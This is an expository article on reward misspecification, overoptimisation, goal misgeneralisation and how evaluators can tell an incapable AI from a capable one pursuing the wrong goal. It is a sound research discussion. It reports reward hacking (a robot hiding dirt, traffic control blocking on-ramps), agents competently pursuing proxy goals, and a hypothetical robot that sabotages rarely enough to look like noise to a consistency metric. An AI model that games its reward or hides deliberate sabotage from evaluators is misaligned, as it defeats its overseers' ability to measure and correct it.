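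Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the agent could plausibly reach. In their simulations of navigation and a robot arm, when the rewards were learned, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC. But Skalse and colleagues found that impossible steps can still affect DARD. Their counterexample uses an environment that moves through three states in a fixed cycle, and two reward functions that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between these reward functions is above zero.

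| Distance | Information about the environment | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | None | Yes, relative to the size of the reward function | No |
| DARD | A model of it | None proved | Fails in some environments |
| STARC | Samples from it are enough for VAL | Yes, relative to the range of returns | Yes |

### How well the distances predict regret

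Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the difference between reward functions, including STARC, EPIC and DARD. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and calculated how closely each measure correlated with regret.

With the same method of rescaling and measuring, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. This test counted regret only for optimal policies, the case that EPIC's bound covers. But it otherwise defined regret as STARC does, relative to the range of returns, so the comparison may favour STARC.

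The other steps also affect the correlation. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Using the largest difference in EPIC's rescaling and measuring steps cut its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. Evaluators who report a reward distance should therefore give the whole formula. Skalse and colleagues call their results indicative but not conclusive about which version works best.

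They also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They didn't halve the distances, so identical rankings should score 0, unrelated rewards about 1.41 and opposite rankings 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| Extra reward for a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
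| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the shaped reward should have scored 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can't cancel out because the formula adds up absolute values. This makes an estimate of 0.9 in a large environment hard to interpret alone. A simple precaution is to include a shaped copy of the true reward and its negative in every comparison, to show where the two ends of the scale fall in practice.

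### Mistaking a means for an end

Reward functions often include some credit for useful intermediate steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a little credit of this kind can be disastrous. Their environment has three states:

- The common state pays 0. An agent that tries to leave usually has to wait a long time.
- The instrumental goal pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
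- The terminal goal pays a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximize average reward per step. Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. One trip through all three states takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

Suppose the given reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental goal. A round trip earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An exact planner therefore stays there and gets the worst true return of any policy.

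Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion, β, by mixing the true reward r with the value V of each state, which reflects the rewards that an optimal agent can expect from there on:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

They also allow for scaling and adding a constant. With the numbers above, a β of 0.021 is enough to make the worst policy optimal. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

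The two kinds of distance also give very different results in this example. With all states weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the true and given rewards is only 0.03, because (0, −1, 100) and (0, 5, 100) are almost perfectly correlated. The STARC distance, in its 0-to-1 form and with a discount factor close to 1, is about 0.94, so the two rewards are close to opposites. The agent can spend at most one step in a hundred at the terminal goal, which makes the error at the instrumental goal much more important than it looks. EPIC's low figure is therefore badly misleading here, though it would be reasonable if the agent could move freely between the states.

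The theorem applies only to this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They admit their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

### Low error with high regret

A learned reward can be almost perfect on its training data and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose a designer learns the cleaning robot's reward from recordings in which the robot hides the dirt only 1% of the time. The learned reward is right for Clean and Idle, at 10 and 2, but gives Hide 11 instead of 0. Its average error on the recordings is 0.11, but an exact planner always picks Hide and has a regret of 10.

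Adding and subtracting the learned returns shows where this regret comes from. With Ĵ for the return under R̂,

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. The outer brackets average the learned reward's errors over what each policy does instead of over the recordings. For the robot, the three brackets are 0, −1 and 11. Hide makes up 1% of the recordings but all of the new policy's behaviour, so the error on Hide counts 100 times as much as it did in the test.

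Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. So no single test error threshold guarantees that a reward is safe for every data distribution.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies when prediction error is informative for systems that make one choice in each context, such as picking a response to a prompt. The paper centres the true and learned rewards by subtracting each one's average over the available actions in each context. The remaining error bounds the regret, provided the data cover the relevant actions well enough. Like subtracting the robot's means, this centring removes errors that affect every action in a context equally. For example, if a rater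 gives high marks to every answer to an easy question, the best answer stays the same.

Lee and colleagues ask whether a reward model should learn scores or the differences between scores in the same context. Learning differences removes the rater's bias towards easy questions, but the estimates can be noisier, so neither method was always better for reward models that are weighted sums of features.

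If a few errors can ruin a policy, correcting a few errors may be enough to repair it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. One of their examples is a traffic system that earns reward for average speed and might block the motorway on-ramps to keep it high. Their method has four steps:

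1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that lost a comparison but had scored higher.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

On a set of tasks where hand-written rewards lead to bad behaviour, this method needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance than learning a reward from scratch. The share of steps where the reward is wrong is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

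### The same reward under stronger optimisation

As with the noisily rational robot, the harm from a poorly matched reward depends on how hard the system optimises. This is easy to see in best-of-N sampling, a common method for language models. The system draws N answers from a reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing N makes the system optimise harder.

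The cleaning robot can work the same way. Suppose that under its reference policy, the robot cleans 30% of the time, idles 69% and hides the dirt 1%. It draws N actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest reward under the designer's original R̂.

| N | Return under R̂ | Return under R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

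The reward distance is 0.65 in every row. At first, more samples help because the robot rarely has to idle. Once N is large, the samples nearly always include a Hide, and R̂ ranks it first. An evaluator who tested only up to N = 10 would conclude that this poor reward worked well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the same pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they optimised harder against a learned reward, the true reward rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimisation.

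Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove an upper bound on the regret of best-of-N sampling:

regret ≤ e(√Ĉ + √C*) + 2R_max √(½ log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N))

Here e is the largest error in the reward model, and R_max is the highest possible reward. Ĉ is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model produces a top answer according to R̂, and C* is the same for R*. The right-hand term shrinks to zero as N grows, but the left-hand term doesn't depend on N, so more samples can't remove it. The left-hand term is largest when the reward model has large errors and the answers it scores highest are rare in the reference model.

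For the robot, e is 10, Ĉ is 100 and C* is about 3.3, so the left-hand term alone is 118. The robot can't lose more than 10, so the bound is useless as a guarantee here. It is more useful for identifying what to measure, namely the reward model's largest errors and how common the answers it scores highest are.

Aminian and colleagues also study a softer method that picks one of the N answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a higher probability. They tested a strong and a weak reward model with a small language model. With the weak reward model, performance fell at large N, and the softer method reduced the loss. When the reward model has no errors, their bounds are better for the ordinary method. The best strength of optimisation therefore depends on how closely the reward matches what people want, so an evaluator should report true returns at several values of N, including the largest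 the system will use.

### What stands in for the true reward

All these calculations need R*, which researchers can observe only in environments they have made up, so they use substitutes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, Aminian and colleagues used a language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated people whose comparisons usually favour the behaviour with the higher true return. These studies can show how errors in a reward grow under optimisation, but not how much the substitute differs from what people want.

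Human comparisons are more direct evidence of what people want, but people may prefer something because of what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables or only want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by their long-term value, a standard method of learning from comparisons recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. In their three-state environment, the resulting reward makes the worst policy optimal. An evaluator who checked this reward against the same kind of comparisons would still find an excellent match.

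Because behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, inferring R* from what people do requires a model of how they turn preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no such model will ever be fully accurate. In their paper on sensitivity, they found that even a very mild error in this model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

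Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data when no true reward is available. They think a large group of similar models is more likely to be right, because several methods produced the same result. This agreement is weaker evidence if all the models were trained on comparisons from the same people, because a mistake in those comparisons may affect every model.

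They also describe how to use a substitute reward R_P when its distance from R* is known:

D(R̂, R*) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + D(R_P, R*)

If R̂ is 0.1 from the substitute and the substitute is 0.3 from the true reward, then R̂ is between 0.2 and 0.4 from the true reward. For a real task, the evaluator can calculate the 0.1 but must estimate the 0.3 from other evidence about what people want.

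## Telling an incapable system from a capable one that pursues another goal

Suppose the cleaning robot receives the designer's reward R̂, which gives 8 for Clean, 10 for Hide and 0 for Idle, and the robot idles. Its capability score is 0. The robot may be unable to work out which action earns the most, or it may be able to but pursue some other reward that is highest for idling. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the second case might be more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

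### Every reward fits every behaviour

An observer can't tell whether the robot is incapable or pursuing another goal just by watching it for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. So even an observer who knows what the system would do in every state can't rule out any reward function.

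Other ambiguities about rewards are easier to handle. An observer doesn't need to know the scale of the reward, and if two rewards would lead a perfect planner to the same behaviour in one environment, the observer can watch the planner in others to try to tell the rewards apart. But if the planner may be flawed in unknown ways, watching it in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. For the idle robot, they are:

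| Planner | Reward function | Why the robot idles |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its input and always idles | 0 for every action | It would idle under any reward |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for Idle, 0 for the rest | Idle earns the most |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for Idle, 0 for the rest | Idle earns the least |

For a policy with many states, the greedy planner's reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The anti-greedy explanation reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, and the two reversals cancel out. The same method works on sensible explanations, so if a planner p with reward R explains some behaviour, the reversed planner with −R explains it too.

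This ambiguity would be a problem for anyone who tried to help the robot achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regret under a reward function R and its regret under −R add up to the whole range between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half the range or more.

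### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then show that the degenerate explanations are always among the simplest:

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that together explain the policy π.
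2. Add a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. The program now produces π.
3. Add a few more lines that turn π into a degenerate explanation, such as "return π whatever the input, and set the reward to zero".
4. The degenerate explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. The amount of code depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation takes one character. The proof therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which all these constructions are short, but which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

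The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the explanation people would accept is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is for human behaviour, with mostly qualitative support. A sensible account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's preferences from what they do.

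This evidence shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it, with the degenerate ones all slightly longer. Even then, a preference for simplicity would favour a reward over its opposite only because the opposite requires two extra minus signs, which is a weak basis for deciding what somebody wants.

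Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

### Changing the reward

The theorem concerns a single policy, but an evaluator who can choose the reward is in a better position because they can collect the policies that the planner produces for many rewards.

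Consider two robots that both idle under R̂. One has an inverting planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward. The other idles whatever reward it receives. Under the true reward R* (10 for Clean, 0 for Hide and 2 for Idle), the inverter hides the dirt and the idler still idles. Adding the negatives of both rewards separates the robots further:

| Reward | Inverter's action | Inverter's score | Idler's action | Idler's score |
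|---|---|---|---|---|
| R̂ | Idle | 0 | Idle | 0 |
| −R̂ | Hide | 0 | Idle | 1 |
| R* | Hide | 0 | Idle | 0.2 |
| −R* | Clean | 0 | Idle | 0.8 |
| Mean | | 0 | | 0.5 |

A planner that ignored the reward would average 0.5 on these tests, so the inverter, which always picks the worst action, must be responding to it. Finding the worst action every time takes as much skill as finding the best. The evaluator can confirm that the inverter is capable by reversing the sign of each reward before the planner receives it. The inverter then scores 1 on every test, while the idler, which ignores the reward, still averages 0.5.

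The remaining explanation for a very low mean is luck, which becomes less plausible as more rewards are tested. A robot that chose among the three actions at random would have a 1 in 81 chance of picking the worst one in all four tests. With ten rewards and their negatives, the chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

The theorem still applies to the inverter in one respect, because we can describe it as a perfect planner that pursues −R or as a planner with a perfectly regular fault, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. A single sign error in the code could produce such a fault. The choice of description makes little difference to a capability measurement, because either way the robot can tell good actions from bad ones and a small repair would make it useful.

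A score far below 0.5 is therefore good evidence of misdirected competence, but misdirected competence doesn't always lower the score that far. Suppose a robot plans perfectly but swaps the rewards for Clean and Hide. It scores 0.8, 0 and 1 on R̂, R* and the third test reward (0 for Clean, 4 for Hide and 10 for Idle), and 1, 0 and 0.6 on their respective negatives. Its mean is 0.57, hardly better than the idler's.

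To catch this fault, the evaluator can look for a rule that describes how the system alters its rewards, such as "swaps Clean and Hide". The evaluator should choose the rule using some of the test rewards and check it on others. Without this check, the rule would be poor evidence, because whatever the system did, some altered reward would fit it.

### Changing the situation

No choice of rewards can distinguish a system with a fixed goal of its own from an incapable one. A robot that idles to save battery power will average 0.5, the same as a robot with a broken motor. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change the surroundings, for example by making idling use more power than resting on a charging dock in another room. The robot with the broken motor will stay where it is, so a robot that reaches the dock from wherever it starts is competently pursuing some goal.

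An evaluator can test a system in only some situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes ambiguous environments, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour elsewhere. Repeating the ambiguous situations would not show the evaluator which goal the system pursues. If the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

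With an agent that developers trained on one fixed reward, the evaluator can only vary the environment.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

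During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, and it usually went past the coin. They counted two kinds of failure separately:

- In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end. The researchers measured this on levels like those in training.
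- In goal misgeneralisation, the agent missed the coin and reached the end. They measured this on the test levels.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had only found coins at the end of the level during training missed them less often than that rate, so "ignores the coin" is a slight exaggeration.

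It is also hard to say exactly what the agent was pursuing instead. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the CoinRun results equally well, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall. An evaluator who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

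Sometimes the training reward doesn't specify which goal is correct. In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things.

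### Preferences that nobody trained

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned only one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal afterwards. They then tested each agent with every pair of objects from a set of 24, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs.

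The agents could have behaved erratically, since they had never had to choose between these objects in training. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a bigger gap between two scores meaning a more reliable choice. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. An agent can therefore have a fairly consistent ranking that no designer specified.

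The ranking also depended on the agent's history. After training on a second goal, agents still placed some value on the features of the first, even when the second goal didn't share them. An evaluator who knows only the most recent training reward may therefore guess the wrong goal. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, so a rule about which feature an agent will learn may not carry over from one experiment to another.

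### How rare the revealing situations can be

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training includes some situations that reveal the error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce return under the true goal. In one of the paper's mazes, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner, so most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

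Goal misgeneralisation is provably possible when training rarely includes levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, the agent's average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore produce this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

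The experiments varied α, the proportion of distinguishing levels, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 for comparison. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse misgeneralised until α reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where a dish normally marked the cheese. These results don't support a general rule that 2% is enough, although 2% helped a lot in CoinRun.

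Evaluators, like trainers, can miss distinguishing levels when these are rare. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, an evaluator who draws 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address the problem in training by letting an adversary pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Their most advanced version prevented goal misgeneralisation at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, but it calculated regret from the exact best possible return. When it had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. An evaluator could search for high-regret situations in the same way if the best return is known or easy to estimate.

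High regret alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents under the proxy goal. The misgeneralising agents had a high return on ordinary levels. On levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, their true return was low but their proxy return was high. This is strong evidence that they were capable but pursued the wrong goal. If both returns had been low, the agents might have been incapable or pursuing a goal nobody had thought of.

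Langosco and colleagues tried a more general test that doesn't require guessing the proxy in advance. It compares two explanations of a recorded path through a grid. The "agent" explanation averages over many possible goals, each being to reach a particular square. The "device" explanation averages over arbitrary policies with no goal. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so lower means a better fit.

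| Behaviour after a change in the grid | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the misdirected policy from the incapable one only because every goal on the list is to reach some square. If the list had included "do exactly what this policy does", that goal would have explained the stuck policy perfectly. The list is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It is reasonable in a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful list is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a "low" test reward,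 and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specify how low.

### Are consistent errors a sign of another goal?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should presumably make the same mistakes again and again, while an incompetent one might fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, base a measurement on this idea. They keep a language model fixed, give it the same question at least 30 times in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

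error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and close to 1 if its errors are almost all scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same science question, the longer attempts were more incoherent even though their accuracy was similar.

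Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to each question reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. The paper infers from these results that future failures on hard tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

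We can use the cleaning robot to test whether consistency lets us infer goals. In this example, the correct action is Clean, and we write each action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance from (1, 0, 0), the list for Clean. This is one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used.

| Robot | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
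| Always idles because its motor is broken | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always hides the dirt because it inverts R* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Cleans 99% of the time, deliberately hides dirt 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The broken robot and the inverter get identical results because a system can fail consistently either from inability or from pursuing a different goal. For example, a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it every time without any goal of misleading anyone.

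The inference also fails in the other direction. The last robot sabotages the job on purpose, but so rarely that its error looks like almost pure noise. With this measure, if a system makes only one kind of mistake on a question, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 minus its error rate. Rare sabotage therefore looks incoherent unless the evaluator identifies what triggers it and tests those cases separately.

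A blog post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the same objection about ability, and notes that a rock would be extremely coherent by this definition. In one of the paper's experiments, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser as it moved step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, and the paper concludes that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. RobertM replies that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability. They were never inclined towards a different objective, so the result provides little evidence about systems that are.

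The paper further divides bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the designers intended. The second gap corresponds to a poor reward match, but the first still combines consistent inability with the consistent pursuit of another goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers, but they worry that it would dominate the errors of highly capable models with poorly specified objectives.

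The finding about longer reasoning may also have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then be a property of the questions. The hot mess paper compares long and short attempts at the same question, but that comparison can't rule this out.

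In a reply on RobertM's post, the paper's side accepts part of the criticism, proposing the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The measurement is useful in this narrower sense because repeated attempts or averaging may fix many of the errors when variance is high, but won't when bias is high. To find out whether a consistent error comes from inability or from another goal, an evaluator still has to change what the system is asked to pursue, which for a language model means changing the instruction.

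## Testing the difference in models that take instructions in language

People who use a language model type a request, such as "clean up my desktop", and never write down a reward function. The model has to work out what they want and then do it. Each link in this chain has a counterpart in the earlier scheme:

| With a reward function | With an instruction | The deleted desktop |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, R* | The user's intention | Neat icons, no files lost |
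| Given reward, R̂ | The words of the instruction | "Clean up my desktop" |
| Reward pursued | The task the model takes itself to have | Empty the desktop |
| Policy | The output | All files deleted |

Something can go wrong between any two rows. The user may leave out an important detail, the model may misread the words or pursue some other task, and it may then carry out that task badly. An evaluator usually sees only the user's words and the model's output.

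### Instructions leave gaps

The comparison fails at the second row because a reward function ranks any two policies, while an instruction ranks only some. "Clean up my desktop" ranks a tidy desktop above a messy one, but it doesn't specify whether to sort the files by date or by type, or whether the user would mind losing two old screenshots. The instruction is like a reward function with most of the values missing, and the model has to fill them in.

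An instruction alone doesn't define a best or worst policy, so an evaluator can't calculate regret or a capability score from it. There is also no equivalent of the STARC distance between two reward functions for measuring how far the words are from the intention. The quality of an instruction also depends on who reads it, whereas a wrong reward function is equally wrong for every planner. For example, a close colleague may understand a request that baffles a stranger.

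In his essay *What is the alignment problem?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes explicit intentions, such as "write a summary for this text", from implicit ones, which are usually numerous and unstated. For example, the summary shouldn't contain invented facts, abuse or harmful advice. The navigation app did its job by optimising exactly the setting it received, but a language model that follows only the explicit instruction will often fail its user.

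### From a sentence to a policy

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, built a system in which people can see how it has interpreted a request. It adds a language stage to a forward-backward system and works in three steps:

1. Imagine: a video model turns a request, such as "do lunges", into a short video of what the task might look like.
2. Project: for each frame, an image-matching model finds the most similar observation in the agent's own recordings.
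3. Imitate: the system averages the features of the matched observations and uses the result as the task vector z. The agent then follows the policy π_z.

The last step computes z with the forward-backward formula. A state's reward is its frequency in the matched frames relative to its frequency in the data, so the formula reduces to a plain average over those frames.

In effect, the system turns the sentence into a reward function and passes it to an ordinary planner. There is no true reward to score the result against, so Sikchi and colleagues used two substitutes. They showed the behaviour to a language model, GPT-4o, which judged whether it fitted the request better than a baseline agent's behaviour. They also calculated a return that is higher when the agent spends time in states like those in the matched frames. This return measures how well the agent copies the video, whether or not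 the video shows what the user meant.

On 25 tasks with four simulated bodies, the judge preferred RLZero to the baseline 83.2% of the time. The closest competitor scored 76.8%, but it needed three to five hours of training for each request, compared with about 25 seconds for RLZero.

Return and the judge's preference can disagree. When asked to make a four-legged body "lie still", RLZero earned about ten times the baseline's return, but the judge preferred RLZero in only two of five runs. Five runs are too few to explain the difference, though a system that copied the wrong video well would produce this kind of result.

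Sikchi and colleagues could often trace a failure to one stage by looking at the video and the matched observations. The video model sometimes failed to generate the requested task, such as a stick figure raising a hand while standing in place. The matching sometimes relied on the background, or confused the Walker's head with its legs because they look almost the same. An evaluator can also supply a video directly, which skips the first stage and tests only the rest of the system.

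Another version of the system goes directly from the sentence to z. The judge preferred it to the baseline 65.7% of the time on the Walker tasks, compared with 91.4% for the full system. It also produces no video to inspect. Most language models resemble this version, because their interpretation of a request isn't directly visible.

### Comparing a full specification with an ordinary request

Even when the interpretation is hidden, an evaluator can change the instruction, keep the model the same and see what happens:

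1. Choose a set of tasks and write a full specification for each one, with a test of success. This takes the place of R*.
2. Give the model the full specification and look for the best performance it can reach with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts.
3. Give it the full specification again, but with only the tools and prompts that ordinary users have.
4. Give it an ordinary request for the same task, with the same tools and prompts as in step 3, and score the output against the full specification.
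5. Run each condition several times and compare the results task by task.

Step 2 is elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

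Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 tasks and gets these results:

| Condition | Tasks done as the user wanted |
|---|---|
| Full specification, best elicitation | 85 |
| Full specification, ordinary set-up | 75 |
| Ordinary request, ordinary set-up | 45 |

The model failed 15 tasks even with every advantage, so those failures look like a lack of capability. It failed another 30 when the ordinary request replaced the full specification. How to classify the remaining 10 depends on the set-up. If the model needed a Python interpreter that ordinary users don't have, it would be odd to call its failure misalignment. Without step 3, the evaluator would have had to attribute the whole 40-point difference between the top and bottom rows to the request.

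This is the planner-first order from the cleaning-robot example. The reward-first order has no clear counterpart here, because it would need the result of a flawless planner given only the ordinary request, and the request doesn't determine what such a planner should do.

The evaluator should publish the elicitation methods with the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities leaves out the elicitation, it applies only to one testing configuration. It cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected some results much more than changing the model version.

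### Codex and the buggy examples

OpenAI's researchers made an early comparison of this kind with Codex, a language model trained on public code. They reported it in the alignment appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to find problems that greater capability wouldn't fix and might make worse.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" starts from Christiano's idea of intent alignment but questions whether a model like Codex has intentions in any clear sense. It suggests that Codex is more accurately described as trying to continue text plausibly than as trying to help. If so, Codex should continue good code with good code and buggy code with buggy code, however well it can program.

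To test this without settling whether Codex has intentions, they wrote down conditions that would be sufficient for misalignment. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and the model is capable of both of the following:

- producing A
- telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B

A model can be capable of something it doesn't normally do. It counts as having an ability if someone can bring the ability out with a better prompt or by fine-tuning the model on far less data than its original training used, or if the model can do another task that requires the ability.

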